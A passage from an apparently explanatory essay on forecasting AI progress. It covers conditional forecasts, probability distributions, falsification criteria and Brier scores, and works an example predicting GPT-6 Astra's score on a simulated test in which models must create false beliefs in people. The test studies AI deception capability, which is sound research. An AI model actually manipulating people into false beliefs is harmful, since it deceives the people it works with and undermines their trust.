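5. **Check the drivers.** A trend should continue only if whatever caused it continues. Where that is uncertain, Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts, such as one for the case in which training continues as usual and another for a long pause.

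6. **State a probability distribution.** A single number hides how uncertain the forecast is. Ho and colleagues put the growth of the best models at 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Extended for three years and converted to a time horizon, this becomes 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

7. **Fix in advance what would count against the forecast.** This includes the test version, the deadline and the exact numbers. AI Futures Project found that coding time horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace of its model's central trajectory, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the one on its published graph, which contained an error. Its marker for the end of 2026 is ambiguous too. A time horizon consistent with *AI 2027* would be about three working weeks according to the group's older model and about a year according to its newer one.

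Even when people agree on a test, they can disagree about whether a forecast was right. ForecastBench measures how well language models predict real events. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster in early 2026 expected AI systems to beat the superforecasters' score on it by 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute claimed in July 2026 that models had already matched that score. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) disputes what the scores on market questions show, because forecasters receive the market price along with each question. Dominus calculates that none of the 527 forecasters tested had reliably beaten that price. The superforecasters' prediction could therefore be considered too cautious or still open, depending on whether models should be compared with superforecasters or with the market price.

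### A worked example

The following example illustrates the procedure by forecasting GPT-6 Astra's score on Slater and colleagues' simulated building test, using new calculations from published scores. OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, 13 months after GPT-5. In the test, a model has to create false beliefs by moving people and objects between rooms. Slater and colleagues didn't test Astra, so anyone who runs Astra on the test can check the forecast.

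GPT-5 solved 350 of the 440 standard false-belief tasks, or 80%, which leaves limited room for improvement. But Slater and colleagues gave it harder tasks that combine four or five belief goals instead of one to three. It solved 140 of these 240 tasks, or 58%, as calculated from their published counts. The quantity to forecast is Astra's success rate on the same 240 tasks, with one attempt at each. For each combination of goals, the researchers generated a story in which all the goals come true, so the highest possible score should be close to 100%.

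No other model has been tested on the harder tasks, so a trend has to come from the standard ones. The table shows a hold-out test that uses the results of the three earliest models (two Claude Haiku models and Gemini 2.5 Pro) to predict those of the three latest. One of the early models solved no tasks, so the log-odds line is computed after adding half a success and half a failure to every model's count.

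| Held-out model | Line in log-odds | Line in percentages | No change | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 26% | 33% | 34% | 36% |
| GPT-5 | 26% | 33% | 34% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33% | 36% | 34% | 48% |

The log-odds line does worse than the no-change baseline for all three models, and the line in percentages does about as well as the baseline. All three methods badly underestimate GPT-5, which isn't surprising, since the two Haiku models are small and the later ones are larger. A log-odds line through all six models predicts more than 99% on the standard tasks by September 2026, but its 95% interval runs from 12% to almost 100%, so past scores on the test are practically useless for this forecast.

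An alternative is to borrow a growth rate from other tests. On the four benchmarks in Epoch's comparison, the best score rose by 0.51, 2.14, 2.10 and 0.78 log-odds in a year, for an average of 1.38. GPT-5's 58% on the harder tasks is 0.34 in log-odds, so if we treat the 13 months as a year:

0.34 + 1.38 = 1.72, or about 85%

We can test this method by leaving out each benchmark in turn and predicting its gain from the average of the other three. The predictions are off by 1.0 log-odds on average, compared with 1.4 for a forecast of no change and 0.5 for the people in the AI Digest's survey. So using the other benchmarks' average gain seems better than assuming no progress, but worse than informed judgment. Its small advantage over assuming no progress disappears if we use the median instead, which raises the average error to 1.4.

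The four gains differ so much that the forecast has to be wide. If gains on such tests follow a bell curve on the log-odds scale, and we allow for having only four of them, there is an 80% chance that Astra's score will be between 54% and 96%. The full distribution is:

| Astra's score on the harder tasks | Probability |
|---|---|
| No higher than GPT-5's (58%) | 12% |
| 58–70% | 9% |
| 70–80% | 16% |
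| 80–90% | 30% |
| Above 90% | 33% |

These probabilities likely still understate the uncertainty. The four benchmarks cover coding, security, computer use and mathematics, and all come from the same year. Their gains are also in the best score by any model, which can exceed the improvement between successive models from one company.

The evidence about what drives these scores gives no strong reason to change the forecast. Epoch's Capabilities Index rose at about its usual rate between GPT-5 and Astra, so general progress had not slowed. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models to act as agents may explain why GPT-5 did as well at acting as at answering questions. If so, more of that training could push Astra's score above the middle of the range, but OpenAI hasn't published enough about the training to estimate by how much.

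A score of 58% or lower would count against the assumption that general progress carries over to creating beliefs. A score outside the 80% interval (fewer than 129 or more than 231 tasks solved) would count against the forecast as a whole. One miss wouldn't refute the method, since an accurate 80% interval should miss one time in five. The code for the tasks is public, so a very high score should count only if Astra also does well on newly generated tasks with different people, objects and rooms. Researchers should also give GPT-5 the same new tasks before OpenAI withdraws it.

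To judge the method, researchers would need many such forecasts and the probability assigned to each, not just a count of hits and misses. The State of AI Report, which makes about ten predictions a year, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses since 2018. That record would be good if its authors had thought each event had an even chance of happening, but poor if they had considered each nearly certain.

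The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, superforecasters scored 0.081 and GPT-4.5 scored 0.101. The 33% forecast that Astra will score above 90% would get a Brier score of 0.45 if it does and 0.11 if it doesn't.
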